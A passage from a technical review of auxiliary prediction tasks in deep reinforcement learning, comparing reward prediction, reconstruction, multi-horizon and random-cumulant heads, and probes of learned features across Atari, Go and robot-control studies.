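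Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, did this with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games. They also ran the opposite test, blocking the gradients from a decoder that reconstructs the image. Counting scores within 5% of each other as ties, they found:

| Blocked gradient | Games better | Games worse | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction | 15 | 22 | 18 |
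| Image reconstruction | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Blocking the reward gradient in DreamerV2 changed the median score only slightly, from 1.64 to 1.68 times that of a professional human player. The mean fell from 11.33 to 6.18, but Hafner and colleagues warn that a few games with very high scores dominate it. Removing layer normalisation, an unrelated component, lowered the mean by a similar amount, to 5.95, and hardly affected the median. Reward gradients seem to have made little difference overall, though blocking them helped in some games and hurt in others. Hafner and colleagues suggest that features not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which could explain the gains.

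Blocking the image gradients lowered the median to 0.04. DreamerV2's design helps explain the drop. Its policy and value losses never reach the encoder, so without the image loss the encoder learns only from predicting the reward and the end of the episode, and from a KL loss. The KL loss measures how much the features computed from the current image differ from those predicted without it. The encoder can lower this loss by ignoring the image, and when rewards are rare, predicting them does little to prevent this.

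The two losses also differ greatly in size. The reconstruction loss sums over 64 × 64 = 4,096 grey pixels, and the reward adds one more term to that sum, with no extra weight. The reward gradient may have mattered little because it was a small part of the total.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, repeated the comparison with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, this time blocking the gradients from reward and value prediction together. They report that performance still depended mainly on reconstruction. This supports the earlier result beyond Atari, but it doesn't separate the effect of reward prediction from that of value prediction. They also found that removing the two-hot loss for rewards and values lowered average performance. As with MR.Q, the form of the loss can affect performance even when the loss isn't the main source of the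 features.

In the UNREAL experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues added pixel reconstruction to A3C on three Labyrinth mazes and retuned the settings, including the loss weight. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control those changes worked best. The researchers attribute the lower scores to too much focus on reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image, since rewarding objects are rarely in view.

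These findings are compatible because A3C's encoder already learns from the policy and value losses, so reconstruction competes with them for capacity. DreamerV2's encoder doesn't learn from those losses, so it depends more on reconstruction. Dreamer's reconstruction can also miss small but important objects. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this was because the ball occupies a single pixel, which contributes almost nothing to the image loss.

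A Dreamer agent can learn without reconstructing its observations. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained one to predict the encoder's output for the next observation instead. Over five seeds on four memory and navigation tasks with sparse reward, it clearly beat DreamerV3 with the same number of parameters and training steps. The two performed about equally on simulated robots.

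In one of their ablations, the network had to match the current output instead of predicting the next one. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, even though the reward loss was still there. In these tasks, the agent needs a loss that makes its features predictive over time, and the reward loss alone couldn't do this.

Some designers now deliberately block reward gradients from the world model. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), agents first explore in search of a reward that they generate themselves. A predictor can learn the task's reward during this phase, but its gradients don't reach the world model, so the model stays independent of the task. The task's reward updates the model only later, when the agent adapts to the task with a small amount of new data.

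### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Reward | Input | Training of the encoder | Competing losses | Result for reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues | Often sparse | Images | Joint with policy and value | Policy, value, pixel control | Helped; exact share unclear |
| Shelhamer and colleagues | Varies by game | Images | Before reinforcement learning; also joint on Pong | None in pre-training; policy and value on Pong | 91–101% of baseline return; joint training better |
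| Lange and colleagues | Informative at most steps; at first constant for the robot arm | Measurements | Separate, alternating with the agent | None | Weakest of three targets |
| Fujimoto and colleagues | Varies by benchmark | Both | Separate | Dynamics, termination | Not isolated; form of the loss crucial on Atari |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* | Informative at every step | Measurements | Separate | Dynamics, termination | Sufficient without dynamics, but not necessary |
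| Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV2 | Varies by game | Images | Separate | Reconstruction, KL, episode end | Little overall effect |
| Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 | Varies by task | Varies by task | Within the world model | Reconstruction, KL, episode end | Reward and value together mattered less than reconstruction |

When reward prediction fails completely, the best-supported explanation is that the reward is uninformative. On the robot arm, reward prediction learned nothing while the reward was constant, and it caught up when hindsight replay supplied varied rewards. But uninformative reward can't explain the rest of the ranking in Lange and colleagues' experiments, because the runner and the humanoid receive a reward for forward movement at every step, and reward prediction still fell behind on both.

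Reward prediction was enough for the spacecraft, where the model predicted five rewards in a row, but not for the humanoid, where it predicted one. The number of steps predicted may partly explain this difference, but the two experiments also used different agents and tasks. An easy check would be to train the spacecraft agent to predict a single reward, with no dynamics loss.

Lange and colleagues' first two explanations are that reward carries too little information or the wrong kind. Comparing reward prediction with next-observation prediction doesn't distinguish between them, because the next observation differs from the reward in both the amount and the kind of information. Training an encoder to predict just one number from the next observation, such as the speed of one joint, would help to separate them. If this encoder did as badly as one trained to predict reward, the small size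 of the target would be the likelier cause.

Their third explanation, redundancy, fits the other studies poorly. UNREAL's encoder already learned from reward through the policy and value losses, and adding reward prediction still helped. Lange and colleagues' encoders had no other source of information about reward, so reward prediction should have been less redundant there, yet it did worse. Redundancy could still play some part, because UNREAL's reward head also benefited from stored experience and a balanced sample.

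Blocking the reward gradient hardly affected DreamerV2, possibly because the image loss was much larger than the reward loss. That imbalance can't fully explain the collapse without image gradients, since the image loss was then no longer shaping the features. The KL loss remained, however, so the experiment doesn't show what reward prediction could achieve alone. Raising the weight of the reward loss while keeping reconstruction would test whether the image loss had masked its effect.

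The effects of input type and of joint or separate training are the hardest to judge. UNREAL used images and joint training, while Lange and colleagues used measurements and a separate encoder, and the two studies also used different learning algorithms. Only Shelhamer and colleagues compared joint training with pre-training in the same study, but they tested only one game and used different data for each method. To separate these factors, researchers would need to train the same agent on the same tasks from images and from measurements, with the reward loss on and off, and with and without policy and value gradients reaching the encoder.

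## Experiments that predict values for other horizons, policies and rewards

Extra heads that predict discounted sums can address two weaknesses of next-reward prediction, which needn't separate states far from a reward and teaches little while every reward is zero. Most of these heads learn from a target of the form

y = c + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where c is a cumulant, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that a chosen policy takes there. For the main value function, c is the real reward and the policy is the agent's own. A side task changes the discount factor, the policy or the cumulant.

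### Many discount factors

A reward of 0.81 now and a reward of 1 two steps later have the same value when the discount factor γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.5 they are worth 0.81 and 0.25. An encoder that supports value predictions for both discount factors therefore has to represent when a reward will come as well as how large it is.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, gave this task to Rainbow, an Atari agent that combines several improvements to DQN. (DQN is a standard agent that learns Q with a deep network and usually takes the action with the highest value.) Their original aim was an agent that discounts hyperbolically, as people and animals often seem to do, so that a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. The usual TD update works only with γᵗ, but a mixture of many exponential discounts gives the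 hyperbolic one. For k = 1,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

The agent therefore has one head per discount factor on a shared encoder, and each learns from the real reward:

yᵢ = r + γᵢ · Qᵢ(s′, a′)

A weighted sum of the heads approximates the hyperbolic value, and the agent acts on that sum.

This agent beat Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game. It differed from Rainbow in both what it learned and how it chose actions, so Fedus and colleagues also trained a version that learned all the horizons but acted on only one, as Rainbow does. That version did nearly as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the side task, even though the many-heads theory predicts that several discount factors shape the features just as their average would.

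The gain also depended on the rest of the agent. The extra horizons improved C51, a simpler agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns, in nine of ten games. But adding prioritised replay, which samples steps with large TD errors more often, made the multi-horizon agent worse in four of the ten. Each step's priority was its average error over all heads, so the agent could spend its updates on steps that mattered only for horizons it never used to choose actions. Using only the longest horizon's error worked better in preliminary runs.

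### A short-term value without bootstrapping

The agent in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* has a head that predicts the discounted sum of the next n rewards:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁

The head uses two-hot classification, and its gradient reaches the encoder together with those of the main value loss, self-prediction and observation prediction. An ablation removed each side task in turn on 28 simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 500,000 steps per task:

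| Removed loss | Mean return (maximum 1,000) | Mean score relative to DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 626 | 5.05 |
| Short-term value | 613 | 4.60 |
| Observation prediction | 615 | 4.29 |
| Self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 |

Without the short-term value, the mean return fell by about 2%, to just below the full agent's 95% interval of 620 to 632. The relative score fell from 5.05 to 4.60, which is within the full agent's interval. This score divides each agent's improvement over random play by that of DrQ-v2, an older agent, so it gives enormous weight to tasks that DrQ-v2 barely learns. On one humanoid task, for example, DrQ-v2 scores 2 and the full agent 15, out of a possible 1,000. The short-term head probably helps here, but only a little.

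The paper's reason for adding this head is that short-term targets are less noisy than bootstrapped ones. The main value target in this agent is R + γⁿQ, where Q is the estimate n steps later, so its variance is

Var(R) + γ²ⁿ · Var(Q) + 2γⁿ · Cov(R, Q)

The short target has only the first term, which usually makes it less noisy. It can be noisier if R and Q tend to cancel. Suppose an agent is certain to collect a reward of 1 but may get it just before or just after step n. R then jumps between 0 and 1, while the full target barely changes. The ablation measured returns, not target noise, so it doesn't test this explanation.

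### Values of other policies

Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call the sequence of value functions that an improving agent has to learn *The Value-Improvement Path*, the title of their paper. They argue that features able to express the value functions of past policies should also suit the next one. A head for a past policy πᵢ has the target

yᵢ = r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, πᵢ(s′))

States that have the same value under the current policy can have different values under a past one. In the corridor with a reward at both ends, the optimal state values of A and E are both 1. Under an earlier policy that always moved right, they are 0.66 and 1. An encoder that has to predict both sets of values can't give the two cells the same representation.

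On Atari games, adding the value-improvement path as a side task roughly doubled the baseline agent's mean and median performance, even though the side task's targets used no reward except the game's own.

*What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) compares policies more directly, but with cumulants that come from the observation instead of the reward. An encoder first learned to predict discounted sums of the observations, or of the changes between them. The experimenters then froze it, and a new network learned the main task from its features. They tried four policies for the side task:

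- The random policy picks every action with equal probability.
- The sticky policy usually repeats the last action.
- The greedy policies each try to maximise one of the cumulants.
- The main-task policy is the one the agent would use to earn reward.

The tests used two small control problems, Mountain Car and Acrobot, and two grid worlds with image observations. Almost every choice beat learning without pre-training. When the cumulants were changes in the observation, the greedy policies helped most across the tasks. The main-task policy was often among the least useful. In Acrobot it made learning slower than with no pre-training, but it did well in the grid worlds.

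The experiment also can't separate the effect of the target policy from the effect of the data, because during pre-training the agent followed the same policy whose values it was learning. A competent main-task policy may visit only a narrow set of states, while a random or greedy one may cover more of the environment. The main-task policy's weak results could therefore reflect poor coverage rather than a problem with its values as targets. Training all four sets of heads on the same stored data would separate the two effects.

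### Random cumulants in Double DQN

A head can also predict a reward that has nothing to do with the task. Lyle and Rowland added such heads to Double DQN, a variant of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. A separate random network turns each observation into one number per head, φₘ(s), and head m treats the change in that number as its reward:

cₘ = 100 · [φₘ(s′) − φₘ(s)]

They chose the factor of 100 from four values they tried. Adding up these changes with discounts gives

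100 · [(weighted average of φₘ over future states) − φₘ(s)]

where the state t + 1 steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. So each head predicts how far the random number will, on average, move from its present value.

Lyle and Rowland compared this agent with others, including an ensemble whose heads all predicted the game's real return. They used five Atari games and a version of Pong that hid every lost point from the agent. Random cumulants generally did well in the two sparse-reward games, the altered Pong and especially Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of moves before scoring. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, which Lyle and Rowland had not expected, but learning was unstable in Seaquest.

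The results in two sparse games fit the theory that random cumulants keep features from collapsing while the reward is zero, but two games are a small sample. Lyle and Rowland also tried to make Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Q*bert sparse by hiding their most common small rewards, but no agent learned to play these versions well.

### Random predictions without the main loss

In *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021) tested whether random targets can train an encoder alone. They put a stop-gradient between the encoder and the policy and value losses.

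Their predictions depend on sequences of actions. In Atari, they cut the picture into 16 patches and applied the same random linear function to each. The signal f for a patch is the absolute change in its number from one step to the next. The first heads predict ordinary discounted sums of these signals. Each later head i belongs to one action aᵢ and usually builds on a randomly chosen earlier head j:

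yᵢ = f(next step) + yⱼ(next step), if the agent takes action aᵢ now

Each head is tied to one action and updates only when the agent takes it. One head might predict how much one patch will change after a move left, plus how much another patch will change if the agent then fires. In a game with 18 actions, eight layers of such heads give 2,320 predictions, none of which uses the reward.

A small experiment illustrates why the actions matter. An agent moves at random in a 7 × 7 room, and the value function depends on a goal in the top row. The only signal is whether a move bumps into a wall. A discounted sum of bumps is the same in cells that mirror each other, so an encoder trained on it can't represent the goal's position. Predictions conditioned on actions distinguish these cells. Along one row, an agent that keeps moving left bumps on its first, second or third move from the three leftmost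 cells, and moving right identifies the three rightmost cells in the same way. Only the middle cell gives no bump within three moves in either direction, so three steps are enough to identify every cell. Zheng and colleagues found that the value error fell to zero at that depth.

They then compared the method with A2C, a version of A3C whose parallel copies update together. Across 49 Atari games, the agent whose encoder learned only from random predictions beat standard A2C. On 12 DeepMind Lab tasks, which are set in 3D worlds, it matched A2C's final performance. Encoders trained only on pixel control or on values at ten horizons did not beat A2C on Atari. When the policy and value losses also trained the encoder, random predictions again matched or beat these alternatives. These results show that random targets can train useful features, but because A2C was a modest baseline even in 2021,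 they don't show that random targets produce a strong agent.

An ablation on six games compared the kinds of prediction. Predictions one step deep did worst in every game. Removing the dependence on actions consistently hurt performance. Predicting the same number of plain discounted sums did worse than the full method in three games, about as well in two and better in one.

### Proto-value networks

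Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, also trained an encoder without the game's reward, but with a simpler target:

yᵢ = cᵢ(s) + γ · (average of Qᵢ(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

The cumulant cᵢ is 1 if a random network's output for the state is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The method adjusts each threshold so that these artificial rewards appear about as often as rewards do in Atari games. Each target averages over actions, so it is the value of a random policy. The method's name comes from proto-value functions, an older set of features that describe how a random walk spreads through an environment.

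Farebrother and colleagues first trained the encoder on 100 of these tasks, using stored play from 46 Atari games. They then froze it and trained only a linear Q head on the real reward for 3.75 million steps, whereas DQN normally trains for 50 million. The linear agent scored higher than DQN in 13 of the 46 games. It also did better overall than linear agents that used features from behaviour cloning (copying the stored actions), self-prediction or random cumulants like those of Lyle and Rowland.

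This is strong evidence that the frozen features were useful, since a linear head can't make up for poor ones. But the two step counts overstate the reduction in rewarded experience, because the stored play came from DQN agents that had learned from the games' rewards. The encoder's training data therefore included parts of the games that a random player would rarely reach.

More tasks helped only up to a point. In tests on five games, the smaller networks learned their best features from about 10 tasks or fewer, while a network eight times as wide did best with 50 to 100. The theory of infinitely many heads does not explain this limit. One plausible cause is that a small encoder can't represent every target well and uses capacity on the wrong ones, but Farebrother and colleagues do not settle the question.

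They also replaced the average over actions with a maximum, so that each head learned the best possible value of its cumulant. The median score fell sharply. Greedy policies had succeeded in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, and the difference may come from the data. There, the agent could follow each greedy policy and see what happened, but stored play may contain few examples of the actions that a greedy policy would take. The maximum then selects actions whose values are overestimated, and bootstrapping passes the errors on.

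### Score and territory in Go

The side tasks above add predictions that differ from the agent's main goal. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), instead predicts parts of the outcome it cares about. Go players win by controlling more of the board at the end. Alongside the probability of winning, KataGo's network predicts the final difference in score and, for each of the board's 361 points, which player will own it:

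- The score target is a probability for each possible final margin.
- The ownership target is a 1 or 0 for each point, which the finished game supplies at no extra cost.

Neither target needs bootstrapping. Wu estimated from an ablation that training without the two predictions would take about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The estimate is approximate because it comes from shorter runs. KataGo's search also gives some weight to the score, so the score head isn't purely auxiliary.

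These targets provide more information for training than a win or a loss alone. Suppose the network gives a player a 70% chance of winning, but the player loses because a group of 20 stones dies. With cross-entropy, the gradient at the output is the predicted probability minus the true label, so the win head sends back a single error of 0.7. This error doesn't identify which part of the position caused it, so the network has to train on many similar games before the irrelevant details average out.

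The ownership heads backpropagate a separate error for each point. If the network was 95% sure of the correct owner at most points but gave the player a 90% chance of keeping each point under the doomed group, the errors are 0.05 at most points and 0.9 under the group. The gradient is therefore concentrated on the part of the board that the network misjudged, and the network can learn from one game what would otherwise take many.

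The score adds information about the margin. A loss by half a point and a loss by 60 points have the same win label, but the position in the first case was nearly good enough to win. The win head is still necessary, because a player who is ahead should accept a smaller margin if it makes winning safer.

This method requires an outcome that divides naturally into parts. A robot's door-opening task that ends only in success or failure has no equivalent of Go's 361 labelled points unless a designer supplies one.

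### Reward information or variety

These gains could come from giving the encoder more information about the reward or simply from giving it many different things to predict. Having more heads isn't enough by itself. When reward was sparse, random cumulants generally did better than the ensemble Lyle and Rowland tested, whose many heads all had the same target. In the six-game ablation by Zheng and colleagues, changing what the heads predicted changed the results even when the number of predictions stayed the same.

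Predicting values at ten horizons failed to train an encoder on its own, but this result does not establish that variety matters more than reward. The test compared 10 reward-based predictions with hundreds or thousands of random ones, and only the random ones depended on chosen actions. A fairer test would give both kinds of target the same number of heads and the same action sequences.

The evidence that reward information matters is better when the task is fixed and rewards are available. Farebrother and colleagues also pre-trained an encoder on each game's real reward, then froze it and trained a linear head as before. These reward-trained features beat the proto-value features in 39 of 46 games, although each result came from a single pre-trained encoder. The two were almost equal in Pong, at 21.0 and 20.1, but in Space Invaders the reward-trained features scored 28,808 against 871.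 This suggests that features learned from random targets can be good in general but still lack information that a particular game requires.

None of these comparisons includes a head that predicts only the next reward as a control, so they can't measure how much predicting a discounted sum adds. The most likely benefits are information about when rewards arrive and, with random cumulants, a training signal before the first reward. Varied prediction targets therefore seem most useful while reward is scarce, and targets tied to reward once there is enough reward to learn from. KataGo's targets are both varied and tied to reward, since each point on the board is a separate prediction and also counts towards the result.

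## What tests of trained networks' features show

Most of the experiments in the last two sections judged a side task by the agent's return, but a higher return doesn't prove that the side task improved the features. The extra loss might act as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting its current targets too closely. Or it might condition the weights better, so that gradients reach every layer at a usable size and any later task trains faster. Shelhamer and colleagues, who pre-trained encoders on side tasks, say it is unclear whether the pre-training captured something about the environment or merely conditioned the weights.

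Conditioning mattered in their experiments. They rescaled each network's layers to equalise the gradients, and without this step pre-trained agents sometimes did no better than random play. But rescaling an untrained network had little effect, so this kind of conditioning can't explain the gains by itself.

### Removing the outputs

In the output-removal test described earlier, Shelhamer and colleagues' agent recovered quickly after losing its policy and value outputs, so most of the slow learning seems to happen in the layers below. But retraining updated those layers too, so the test doesn't establish that the old features were good enough unchanged. They may only have been a good starting point, or the trained weights may have been better conditioned than random ones.

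Two controls would help separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze the encoder and retrain only the outputs, which would show whether the old features were sufficient. They could also shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys the features. If the shuffled agent also recovered quickly, conditioning would be the more likely cause. Farebrother and colleagues ran a test similar to the first control, using linear heads on frozen, reward-trained encoders. The high scores suggest that such features can be sufficient without further training.

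The agent in the output-removal test had no side tasks, so although the result is a reason to want good features early, it isn't evidence that reward prediction would supply them.

### Reading reward from a trained agent's features

Shelhamer and colleagues also tested what information the features of an ordinary A3C agent contain. They froze the trained network, attached a new head to the layer that feeds the policy and value outputs, and trained the head on one of their side tasks, using data from the trained policy. The table gives the head's accuracy as a percentage of what a network achieved when all its layers trained on that task:

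| Task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 99 | 63 | 67 | 29 | 25 | 44 |
| Dynamics | 91 | 33 | 43 | 38 | 42 | 117 |
| Inverse dynamics | 56 | 62 | 58 | 69 | 62 | 81 |

Accuracy dropped further on data from random play, so the features seem to suit mainly the states that the current policy visits.

These percentages are hard to compare across games because the reference networks differed in quality. On random play, these fully trained reward predictors had an F1 score of 0.99 in Pong but only 0.03 in Seaquest. (F1 combines the share of predicted rewards that were real with the share of real rewards that were predicted, and 1 is perfect.) If the Seaquest reference was just as poor on the trained agent's data, reaching 67% of its performance means very little.

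Features trained on reward can be bad at predicting reward because the agent learned values and a policy, which need different information. Suppose an agent will soon collect a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. The value is 1 just before the reward and 0.99 one step earlier, while the next reward jumps from 0 to 1. Features that give the value to within 2% are excellent for the value head but may not identify the step that brings the reward. Recovering the reward from values requires subtracting the discounted value of the next state, which the value head never has to compute. The policy head needs only enough information to choose an action. Earlier layers may also contain reward information that the last layer discards.

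The decoding results suggest that ordinary training does not always produce everything a reward head needs, because the new head did nearly as well as full training only in Pong. Shelhamer and colleagues acknowledge that reward prediction "may seem redundant" for an agent that already learns values, and these results count against the strongest version of that objection.

However, a network's features can lack information that the agent doesn't need. The three games with the lowest reward accuracy, Space Invaders, BeamRider and Breakout, are also the three where reward pre-training slightly lowered the final return. With three runs per game this may be chance, but there is no sign here that those agents lacked information they needed.

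*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reported a similar result in another early test. It trained linear classifiers to predict details of the game state from the features of agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. The classifiers did poorly compared with the baselines, though the paper calls these results preliminary.

### Feature rank and the ability to learn new targets

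An agent's value function changes whenever its policy improves or it finds a new source of reward, so its network has to keep learning new targets. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measured this ability directly. They saved copies of three kinds of agent during training on Atari games. They then trained each copy for a fixed number of updates to reproduce the outputs of a new random network, and measured the remaining error.

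Later copies did modestly worse on average in most games, a decline that Lyle and colleagues call capacity loss. They also trained networks to fit a series of 30 random targets on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Small networks got steadily worse at fitting new targets, while the largest, with about a million parameters, got better.

They also used feature rank, a measure that takes less computation and approximates how easily a new output layer could distinguish states. Feature rank is the number of singular values of Φ/√n that exceed a small cut-off, here 0.01, where each row of the matrix Φ contains the features of one of n sampled states. When the columns of Φ are orthogonal, these singular values are the root-mean-square sizes of the features.

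For example, suppose an encoder has two features. One is 1 in every state, and the other is 0.005 in half of the states and −0.005 in the rest. The singular values are 1 and 0.005, so the feature rank is 1. A linear head could still separate the two groups of states by giving the small feature a very large weight, but gradient descent would take a long time to learn that weight.

*Plasticine* (2025) defines a related measure, stable rank, as the smallest number of singular values that make up more than 99% of the sum of all of them. If every feature shrinks a thousandfold, the stable rank stays the same, while the feature rank can fall to 0. Feature rank can therefore detect the collapse towards zero that the theory of many heads predicts when reward is absent. But because feature rank depends on the scale of the features, it is hard to compare across architectures.

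Lyle and colleagues found that feature rank was higher in Pong, where rewards are frequent, than in Montezuma's Revenge, where they are very rare. Rank collapsed most in QR-DQN, an agent with many outputs that each predict a different quantile of the return. This result also fits the theory, because all these outputs have a target of zero until the agent finds a reward. Random cumulants, which help Double DQN in Montezuma's Revenge, also raised its feature rank there.

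Lyle and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently high feature rank is necessary for learning but not sufficient. Among games where the Rainbow agent fell short of human performance, low-rank agents scored less than half as much as an average human. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one agent's score improved only after its features had recovered from collapse. That timing fits their conclusion, but finding a reward by chance could have caused both the recovery and the improvement. Experiments that deliberately change the features provide stronger evidence.

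### Side heads that preserve the initial features

To prevent capacity loss, Lyle and colleagues added ten linear heads to the encoder and trained them to reproduce their own initial outputs, multiplied by 100. The method, called InFeR (Initial Feature Regularization), has the loss

L(InFeR) = Σ [gᵢ(x; θ) − 100 · gᵢ(x; θ₀)]²

where gᵢ is the output of head i, θ is the network's current weights and θ₀ its initial ones. The loss weight was 0.1.

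InFeR improved Rainbow overall on 57 Atari games, with the largest gains in games where Rainbow fell short of human performance. Double DQN normally earned no reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but with InFeR it overtook standard Rainbow late in training, even though it still explored only by taking occasional random actions.

InFeR's targets are fixed random functions of the current observation, so they contain no information about reward or about what happens next. InFeR is therefore good evidence that a side head can raise returns just by keeping the network able to learn. Part of the benefit of any side task might come from this effect, so a gain from reward prediction doesn't prove that the information about reward helped. Reward prediction is probably a poor substitute for InFeR before the first reward, though, because the reward targets are all zero until then.

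Lyle and colleagues tested whether InFeR works simply by giving the value head random features. They attached the outputs of a random network to Rainbow's features. This agent did no better than ordinary Rainbow, so the benefit seems to come from how InFeR changes training in the earlier layers.

InFeR also slowed learning in some games, such as Asteroids. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced this disadvantage and sometimes reversed it, which suggests that the side heads were using capacity that the value function needed.

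Researchers are still revising how they measure capacity loss, now often called plasticity loss. Many count dormant neurons, which are much less active than others in their layer. But *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that, in a newer architecture, this count misses units that can no longer learn. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls its measures only "correlative indicators" of learning capacity. Larger networks do not always avoid the problem. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks developed more dormant neurons and much smaller gradients late in training.

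### Forecasting returns with reward probes

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train on frozen features to find out what information the features contain. If probe results could predict an agent's returns, researchers could compare encoders without training a full agent on each one.

*Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with nine encoders that had learned from stored Atari play without seeing rewards. For each encoder, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict whether a state brings a reward. They then trained a Rainbow agent on the same frozen features for 100,000 steps, with ten runs in each of nine games.

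The encoders' ranking by reward-probe score closely matched their ranking by game score, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means the rankings are identical). For probes that predicted an expert's actions, the correlation was only 0.39. In four of the games, reward probes also had a higher correlation than probes for details such as object positions (0.78 against 0.53). A reward probe takes about 10 minutes to train, compared with 8 to 12 hours for one agent.

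Probe scores predict how the encoders rank by game score better than they predict how much their game scores differ. Two encoders with almost equal probe scores, 67.4 and 67.7, led to game scores of 0.50 and 0.83 times human performance.

The nine encoders are also not nine independent cases, because the four with the best game scores all came from the same basic pre-training recipe, which none of the other five used in full. The rank correlation is 0.8 among those four and 0.7 among the other five, but with so few encoders this is weak evidence that the probe can rank variants of one recipe.

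Zhang and colleagues warn that the probe can't rank encoders when reward is too easy to predict, for instance because every step brings a reward. It also fails if rewarded states look so distinctive that even an untrained encoder separates them.

These results don't imply that training an encoder to predict reward will raise its return. The nine encoders had never trained on reward, so their probe scores reflected how much their features captured in general. A reward-prediction loss directly trains the encoder to do what the probe measures, so it can raise the probe score without improving anything else.

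### Features under different side tasks

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared encoders trained with eight side tasks, including reward prediction, and encoders trained with none. A DQN agent first learned from pictures to reach one goal in a maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new value network for each of 173 goal positions. They tested 150 encoders in total.

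Reward prediction and input reconstruction were generally not useful for this transfer. This is unsurprising for reward prediction, because the next reward only distinguishes states beside the original goal from all the others. With ReLU, the standard activation function, the best side task was learning value functions for five imaginary goals spread around the maze.

Wang and colleagues also measured six properties of the features, five of which are in the table. The sixth is non-interference, which is high when updates for some states do little to worsen predictions for others.

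| Property | Meaning of a high value | Encoders that transferred best |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | Values change gradually as the features change | High |
| Dynamics awareness | Successive states have more similar features than random pairs | Medium to high |
| Diversity | States with similar values still have different features | Medium |
| Orthogonality | Feature vectors of different states are nearly at right angles | Medium |
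| Sparsity | Most features are zero in any one state | Medium |

The best encoders never had extreme values of any property, so maximizing a single property is probably a mistake. Echchahed and Castro likewise argue that a representation with too much information can slow learning, while one with too little can rule out the optimal policy. The properties also didn't determine performance, since ReLU encoders with similar measurements could transfer very differently.

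An auxiliary task's effect also depended on the network's activation function. Learning values for five goals increased dynamics awareness and improved transfer in networks with ReLU, but worsened both in networks with FTA, an activation function that produces many features that are mostly zero.

In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues trained Rainbow on the default versions of three Atari games and reused its frozen features on other versions of those games. The features generally transferred, and training greatly increased complexity reduction, as in the maze. But dynamics awareness fell during training in two of the three games, so high dynamics awareness may help only in some environments.

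### Information that the policy doesn't use

A successful probe shows that the features contain information, but not that the policy uses it. In the two-room example with a light, an encoder could represent the light perfectly while the policy and value heads gave it zero weight. A probe would then read the light with complete accuracy, but removing the light from the features would not change the agent's behaviour.

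A linear probe can fail even when the features contain the information it tests for. In the maze experiments, none of the pre-trained encoders beat learning from scratch when the new value function was linear, but many did when it had two hidden layers. The features of those encoders therefore contained useful information in a form that a linear value function couldn't use.

Changing the training loss and then probing the features gives better causal evidence than comparing finished encoders. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) used this method with agents that must infer hidden facts about their task. Training the encoder with policy gradients as well as a prediction loss brought its features no closer to the ideal beliefs than the prediction loss alone. This suggests that prediction was responsible for those features,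 but doesn't show how much the policy relied on them. Researchers could test that by removing the part of the features that a probe uses and checking whether the agent's actions change.

Such experiments also need to remove the side task without removing the data it learns from. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), an agent had to track a hidden state. At each step it also received a symbol that identified the state 10% of the time. With a side head that predicted the symbol in advance, the agent's reward was 0.93 and its probe score, a measure of how well the features encoded the hidden state, was 0.47. Without the head but with the symbols still visible, the reward was 0.90 and the probe score was 0.38. Most of the apparent benefit of prediction therefore came from the symbols alone.

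## Experiments on when reward prediction fails

Reward prediction can't train features while the reward stays constant, as Lange and colleagues found with the robot arm. It can also fail when rewards vary, because the head predicts zero almost everywhere, a larger loss outweighs the reward-prediction loss, or the reward-prediction gradient works against the main task. Researchers have tested remedies for most of these problems, though often in agents that use the predicted reward directly.

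### A reward predicted one step late

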